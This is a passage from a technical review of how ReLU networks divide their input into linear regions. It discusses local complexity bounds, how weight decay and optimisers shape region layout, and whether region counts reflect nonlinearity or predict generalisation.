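The density ρ_z can't exceed 1/(σ√(2π)), which is about 8 when σ is 0.05. Local complexity is therefore at most 8 times the sum of the neurons' average gradients. Each layer's weights multiply the gradients, so halving every weight in the network halves the upper limit on a first-layer neuron's gradient and divides a third-layer neuron's limit by eight.

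Patel and Montúfar also state a stronger bound, based on the smallest weights and biases that could produce the same function. As stated, it can't hold for every network, because local complexity depends on which weights produce the function. For example, with data spread evenly from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.05, a single neuron with weight 1, bias 0.5 and output weight 0.0001 has a local complexity of about 1. A neuron with weight 0.01, bias 0.005 and output weight 0.01 produces the same function, and with these values the stated bound is only about 0.002. The bound based on gradients doesn't have this problem.

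They also argue, less formally, that late in training local complexity is at most of order log(1/λ), where λ is now the strength of weight decay. This dependence is weak, since raising λ a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, only halves the logarithm.

To test this, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on part of MNIST, using different strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay tended to give a lower final local complexity, and the late fall came earlier. A straight-line fit to the quantity in their bound explained 70% of the variation in final local complexity. Some of this could come from the measure itself, which can fall when weights and biases shrink together, even if no boundary moves. They used Adam here, as in their other experiments that name an optimiser, so the results concern weight decay and not the update rule.

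### Small initial weights and aligned neurons

Boundaries can also bunch together early in training, before the network has fitted anything. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to fit five points, with heights 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Larger initial weights led to a more complicated curve, but with small ones the network usually joined the points with straight lines, which takes only three bends. The breakpoints lined up while the training error stayed about the same, and the error fell afterwards.

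A smaller example shows why. Suppose there are two training points, x = 1 and x = 2, both with target 1. Two neurons have equal positive output weights, and each has an input weight of 0.001. One has bias 0, so it switches at x = 0. The other has bias −0.0005, so it switches at x = −0.5. Both are on at both training points. The network's output is still almost zero, so the error is nearly 1 at each point, and gradient descent makes the same changes to both neurons. For every 3 units it adds to the input weight, it subtracts 2 from the bias.

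Once the weights have grown by 0.03 and the biases have fallen by 0.02, the neurons switch at −0.645 and −0.661. These boundaries started 0.5 apart and are now less than 0.02 apart. With initial weights and biases 1,000 times larger, the same changes would have moved the boundaries only to about −0.02 and −0.505.

While all the weights are tiny, how training moves a neuron depends on its output weight and on which training points switch it on. Neurons turn towards the same direction if the same points switch them on and their output weights have the same sign. Maennel and colleagues prove that, with vanishingly small step sizes and initial weights, a network with one hidden layer can learn only finitely many functions from a given set of data, however wide it is. If K training points lie on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 bends, or 11 for five points.

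In practice, initial weights aren't vanishingly small, so the boundaries end up very close together but don't quite coincide. An exact count would still give 201 regions for 200 neurons with a one-dimensional input, but most would be so narrow that a count based on sampled points would miss them.

In the idealised case, if every input lies between −1 and 1 and every target is positive, the theory predicts a function that a single neuron could produce, which usually can't fit the data. Maennel and colleagues point out, however, that with more realistic initial weights, some neurons remain in other positions and become important later.

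The update rule affects where aligned neurons end up. In the example with two training points, gradient descent changes the weight and the bias in a ratio of 3 to 2, so both neurons move toward −2/3. A rule that used only the sign of each gradient, as Adam does on its first step, would change the weight and the bias by equal amounts, so both neurons would move toward −1.

### Comparing SGD, Adam and newer optimisers

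Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a similar difference with two inputs. In their data, one class forms a single cluster on the left. The other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it, so the best boundary between the classes is bent. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, no biases and small initial weights.

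With gradient descent, most neurons came to point left or right along the horizontal axis, and the decision boundary was straight. With Adam, they settled into three main directions, one left and two diagonally right, and the decision boundary was bent and closer to the best possible one. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that neurons converge to these directions for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and for a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient.

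The two clusters on the right explain the difference. A neuron that points roughly to the right is on for most of both clusters, and their upward and downward pulls on it nearly cancel. Gradient descent takes only a small vertical step in response to the remainder, so the pull to the right dominates. The sign rule takes a full-sized vertical step however small the remainder is, and the neuron ends up on a diagonal.

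These networks have one hidden layer and no biases, so each neuron's boundary is the line through the origin at right angles to its weights. Vasudeva and colleagues report only neuron directions and decision boundaries, but we can work out the regions from the directions. In the limit, gradient descent puts every boundary on the same vertical line, which leaves two regions, while Adam's three directions give three lines and six regions. Until the lines coincide exactly, 100 lines through the origin make 200 regions under either optimiser. The optimisers differ in how the boundaries bunch together, and so in which regions are large.

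This is the clearest evidence that an update rule can change the layout of regions. The learning rates also differed, at 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam, but the proofs make this an unlikely explanation for the result. How far the finding extends is less clear, because the theory depends on small initial weights, a single layer and a task designed to separate the two methods.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested networks on MNIST digits with a coloured patch in the corner that indicated the class during training. A network trained with SGD made the same predictions as a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for a network trained with Adam. Adam's decision boundary was therefore probably less straight, but these figures don't measure how many regions either network had. A decision boundary can bend only where it meets a region boundary, so a bent one requires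 more than one region, but a straight one can also cross any number of regions. For example, a function of one input whose slope goes from 1 to 3 to 2 has three regions, but it crosses zero at most once because it is always rising.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should judge optimisers by the kind of solution they find as well as by their speed. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They tuned each optimiser separately but kept the starting weights and batch size the same.

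This is close to the clean comparison described at the start, but it measured the hidden layer's outputs, not the regions. With Shampoo, the outputs had a lower effective rank, meaning that they varied mainly in fewer directions. In one of Patel and Montúfar's experiments, rank and local complexity were positively correlated over six runs, at 0.85 for the second layer, 0.96 for the third and 0.99 for the fourth. The lower rank therefore suggests, but does not show, that Shampoo also leaves fewer boundaries near the data.

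The two kinds of rank differ, though, because Patel and Montúfar count the directions in which a layer's output can vary around a single input, while Pascanu and colleagues look at variation over the whole dataset. Suppose a network takes one number as input, and as that number increases, its two hidden outputs trace a path that goes right and then turns upwards. Around almost any input, the hidden output varies in only one direction, but over the whole path it varies in two. Adding a boundary can therefore raise the rank over the dataset without raising the rank around a single input.

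Muon, a newer optimiser related to Shampoo, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update has about the same strength in all its independent directions. Small differences between neurons' updates would count almost as much as what the updates have in common, which might keep neurons from aligning. This is a guess, since none of these comparisons includes Muon.

None of these studies counted the regions of otherwise identical networks trained with different optimisers. The closest comparison is between two separate studies. Zhu and colleagues, who trained with SGD, saw the density of boundaries near images fall and then rise, as Hanin and Rolnick had with Adam. This suggests that the early fall and rise doesn't depend on the optimiser, but the two studies also used different tasks and measures.

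A controlled experiment at this scale would take little compute. It could compare optimisers at the same training error as well as after the same number of steps, since a faster optimiser may be further along in training. It would also need to count regions near the data and across a whole plane. Otherwise, an optimiser that pushed boundaries away from the data would look the same as one that removed them.

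## What region counts say about the learned function

The number of regions does not measure how much the learned function changes from one region to the next. Researchers count regions largely to measure how complicated the function is, but a gain or loss of regions during training does not necessarily mean that the function has become more or less complicated.

### From count to complexity

A network can compute a different linear function in each region. It takes many straight pieces to follow a curve closely, or to form a function that rises and falls often. Because more regions allow a more complicated function, their number seems like a natural measure of complexity.

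The number of regions a line crosses limits how often a network's predicted class can change along it. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, and its choice changes ten times along a line. The score must cross zero ten times, and each linear piece can cross zero at most once, so the line passes through at least ten regions. Qi and colleagues use similar reasoning to derive a minimum number of pieces from the number of label changes along a line.

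The converse is false, because a function can have many regions and still be simple. Consider three functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

| Function | Regions | Sum of slope changes | Area between the function and a straight line joining its ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 up to 0.5, then −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Slope 1 up to 0.5, then 1.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| 100 equal pieces with slopes alternating between 1 and 1.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.000025 |

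The first two functions have the same number of regions, but one is a tent and the other is almost a straight line. The third has 50 times as many regions as the tent, yet stays within 0.00005 of a straight line. The last two columns also differ, because many tiny ripples add up to a large total change in slope but enclose almost no area.

Real networks can resemble the third function. Zhang and Wu found that the slopes in neighbouring regions around an MNIST image were very similar. A count can also understate what a function does, since one region can contain several classes.

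Even when a task needs many pieces, having enough of them doesn't guarantee a good fit. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width to reproduce piecewise linear functions on an interval. The networks needed 108 neurons before all three runs came within 0.02 of a four-piece target everywhere on the interval. No network fitted a target with 24 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons and, at the usual rate of about one region per neuron, would have about 190 regions on the whole line.

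### Many regions with little bending

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues tested how well region counts reflect nonlinearity in larger networks. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network modelled on VGG (VGG8) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10.

They measured nonlinearity by the area in the last column of the table, which they call absolute deviation. Along a straight path from x₀ to x₁,

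absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

where f is one of the network's class scores and a is the straight line that joins f(x₀) to f(x₁). A network with ten classes has ten such areas. Gamba and colleagues combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

For each of 1,024 training images, they shifted the image to eight positions around a circle and joined the copies with straight lines to form a loop. To count regions, they calculated how far along the path each neuron would switch, moved to the nearest switch, and repeated from there. Unlike evenly spaced sampling, this finds every region longer than a tiny threshold. The average loop crossed about 78,000 regions in VGG8 and roughly four times as many in ResNet18, which has four to five times as many neurons.

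Within a network, loops with more regions did not reliably have more deviation. Across the training conditions, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that they ranked the loops identically.

Gamba and colleagues also made changes that should make the learned function more nonlinear, such as replacing true labels with random ones or removing data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images). They recorded the share of CIFAR-10 loops on which each measure rose:

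| Change | Network | Deviation rose | Number of regions rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random labels instead of none | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% random labels instead of none | ResNet18 | 100% | 95% |
| All labels random instead of none | VGG8 | 100% | 0% |
| All labels random instead of none | ResNet18 | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation instead of augmentation | VGG8 | 98% | 66% |
| No augmentation instead of augmentation | ResNet18 | 100% | 3% |

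Training on random labels increased the number of linear regions in ResNet18 and decreased it in VGG8, although both networks became more nonlinear. Removing data augmentation also made ResNet18 more nonlinear, but usually reduced its number of regions.

The networks trained on true and random labels apparently also differed in weight decay, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule, which weakens the comparison. Deviation also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies the deviation by ten without changing any prediction or moving any boundary, so part of the increase with random labels could come from larger scores. Neither problem makes the region count a better measure, since going from true to random labels raised it in one architecture and lowered it in the other.

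Both measures were usually higher after training than before, and the number of regions rose on 79 to 100% of loops. The increase was larger and more consistent than in most of the small networks described earlier. But some layers of ResNet18 started with weights very close to zero, so its starting count may not be typical.

The two measures differed most clearly when ResNet18's width changed. With 20% random labels, test error showed a pattern called double descent. It fell as the network widened, rose to a peak at the width where the network first fitted every training label, then fell again. Deviation peaked at the same width and fell in wider networks, while the number of regions rose throughout. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but were less nonlinear than some narrower ones.

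### Why counts fail to predict generalisation

Novak and colleagues compared the number of transitions with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. From their large sweep, they took 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The number of transitions did not in general track the gap across these networks, or across 2,097 networks with at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-100.

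They attribute this to network size. More neurons produce more transitions, but larger networks often generalised better. Adding neurons can raise the count without changing the function much. For example, suppose we replace the neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) with ten neurons, each with a tenth of the output weight, whose switching points are spaced 0.001 apart around 0.5. The function then has ten breakpoints instead of one, but its output changes by at most 0.00125.

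A different quantity did track the gap on every dataset they tried. The input-output Jacobian, J, is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per pixel. The entry J_ij is the rate at which the probability of class i changes as pixel j changes. Its norm combines all the entries:

‖J‖ = √(sum of all J_ij²)

Novak and colleagues average this norm over test images, which doesn't require labels. Adding small random noise with standard deviation s to each pixel changes the probabilities by about s·‖J‖ (root mean square).

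For example, suppose a network sorts two-pixel images into two classes. The first class's probability has slopes 0.3 and 0.4, so the second's has −0.3 and −0.4. The norm is √0.5, or about 0.71, and noise of 0.01 in each pixel typically changes the probabilities by about 0.007.

The Jacobian measures how steep the function is within a region, which a count of boundaries leaves out. Splitting one neuron into ten multiplies the transitions but leaves the Jacobian almost unchanged at most inputs. However, the Jacobian measures sensitivity rather than nonlinearity, so even a network with a single linear region can have a very large Jacobian.

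The Jacobian norm predicts test performance partly because it reflects the network's confidence. Novak and colleagues found that slopes of the raw scores predicted test performance less well than slopes of the probabilities. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the slope of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Most images with the highest Jacobian norms were misclassified, but some confidently misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

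The number of transitions tracked generalisation much better when Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. The generalisation gap and the number of transitions were usually both smaller with true labels than with random ones, with data augmentation than without it, and with ReLU than with HardSigmoid units. Only the optimiser comparison didn't follow this pattern. The two networks in a pair have the same number of neurons, so differences in size can't obscure the relationship.

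Two of these comparisons are less convincing than they seem. A HardSigmoid unit is flat, then rises, then is flat again, so it has two switching points, while a ReLU has one. Novak and colleagues counted transitions along paths made by shifting an image sideways, a change that augmentation trains a network to ignore. The comparison of true and random labels has neither problem, but Gamba and colleagues found the opposite result in VGG8. The relation between counts and generalisation may therefore differ between architectures, even when each comparison keeps the architecture fixed.

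### Weighting boundaries by how much they bend the function

Recent theory adds up the sizes of the slope changes at boundaries instead of counting the boundaries, so larger changes count more. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study a norm that depends on the size of the weights a network needs to compute a function. For ReLU networks, the norm is based on the product of the absolute weights along each path from input to output, summed over all paths. They prove that, for functions of one input, the sum of the sizes of the slope changes is at most twice this norm, whatever the network's depth.

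The sawtooth networks have few neurons but a large norm. Ten tents in a row make 1,023 breakpoints, each of which changes the slope by 2,048, so the norm must be at least about a million. If every tent is only a sixth as high, the signal never reaches the next tent's peak, and the output is a single tent with two pieces instead of 1,024, about 1/118,000 as high as the original. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that depth adds little to what a ReLU network with one input can compute when the norm, rather than the number of neurons, is limited.

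Like the bound from the theory of large steps, a bound on this norm doesn't limit the number of regions, because each change in slope can be tiny.

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, also take the position of each boundary into account. They study how the distribution of the data affects the role of the weighted sum of slope changes from the theory of large steps, which earlier papers extended to many inputs. As with one input, slope changes in the middle of the data get more weight than those at the edge.

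Unlike a raw count, this sum leads to an upper bound on the generalisation gap. If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional balls, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2m+4)) for n examples, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate depends on m, not on the number of pixels. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples when m is 1 and about 17 million times as many when m is 10. For one input and noisy data, Qiao and colleagues prove a much faster rate of about n^(−4/5) for the squared error away from the edges of the data, provided the training error falls below the noise level.

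The weighting also shows where large steps fail to prevent memorisation. If all the inputs lie on a sphere, a neuron's flat boundary can separate any one of them from the rest. The neuron then responds only to that example, and its weight in the sum contains a factor of 1/n². Liang and colleagues use such neurons to construct networks that fit data on a sphere exactly and still satisfy the sharpness limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

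Weighting regions by their size has been less informative so far. Muthivhi and van Zyl report both the number and the average area of the regions in a plane. On MNIST, number times average area is 1,492 for the ordinary classifier and 1,445 for SimCLR, because the regions fill nearly the same total area. The average therefore adds little information beyond the count. They also measure how elongated the regions are, but they use the height and width of an upright box around each region, so a thin diagonal region can appear as compact as a square.

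### Where counts remain useful

A low count is more informative than a high one, because a function with few regions can't change direction often along any line, while a function with many regions may be complicated or almost straight. So when the architecture, the counted area and the method stay the same, a collapse in the count is a reliable sign that the function has become simple. This happened in Qi and colleagues' networks on 10,000 random points and in Muthivhi and van Zyl's collapsed SimSiam network.

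Smaller differences in region count are harder to interpret, even between networks with the same architecture. On FashionMNIST, Muthivhi and van Zyl's ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy. The same network trained with triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart, had fewer regions (41,413) but higher accuracy (82.0%).

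Qi and colleagues also ran a small comparison of optimisers, which the studies in the last section lacked. After 10,000 epochs on 5,000 random points, networks trained with Adam had 452 regions and networks trained with SGD had 962. The other settings stayed the same, apparently including the learning rate, and SGD usually needs a higher rate than Adam. The SGD networks may therefore have stayed closer to their starting count of about 1,151 only because they had made less progress in training. The counts alone can't rule out this explanation or show that SGD found a different kind of function.

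*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* gives some theoretical support for measurements near the data, with a bound that connects local complexity to the network's average slope. The bound weakens if later layers greatly magnify their inputs, because larger output weights make the function steeper without moving a boundary. Patel and Montúfar leave bounding the generalisation gap in terms of local complexity to future work.

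Raw region counts can be unreliable even when measured near the data. Gamba and colleagues compared ResNet18 networks trained on true labels with ones trained on 20% random labels. Deviation separated the two on every kind of path they tried, but the number of regions did not reliably separate them on paths close to the training images.

The number of regions matters directly when optimising over a network's inputs, the task Plate and colleagues had in mind. Even two neighbouring regions with almost the same slope can add to the computation, because an exact method has to allow for both activation patterns. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that many regions are redundant, but treats the number of regions as highly relevant to such problems and aims to reduce it.
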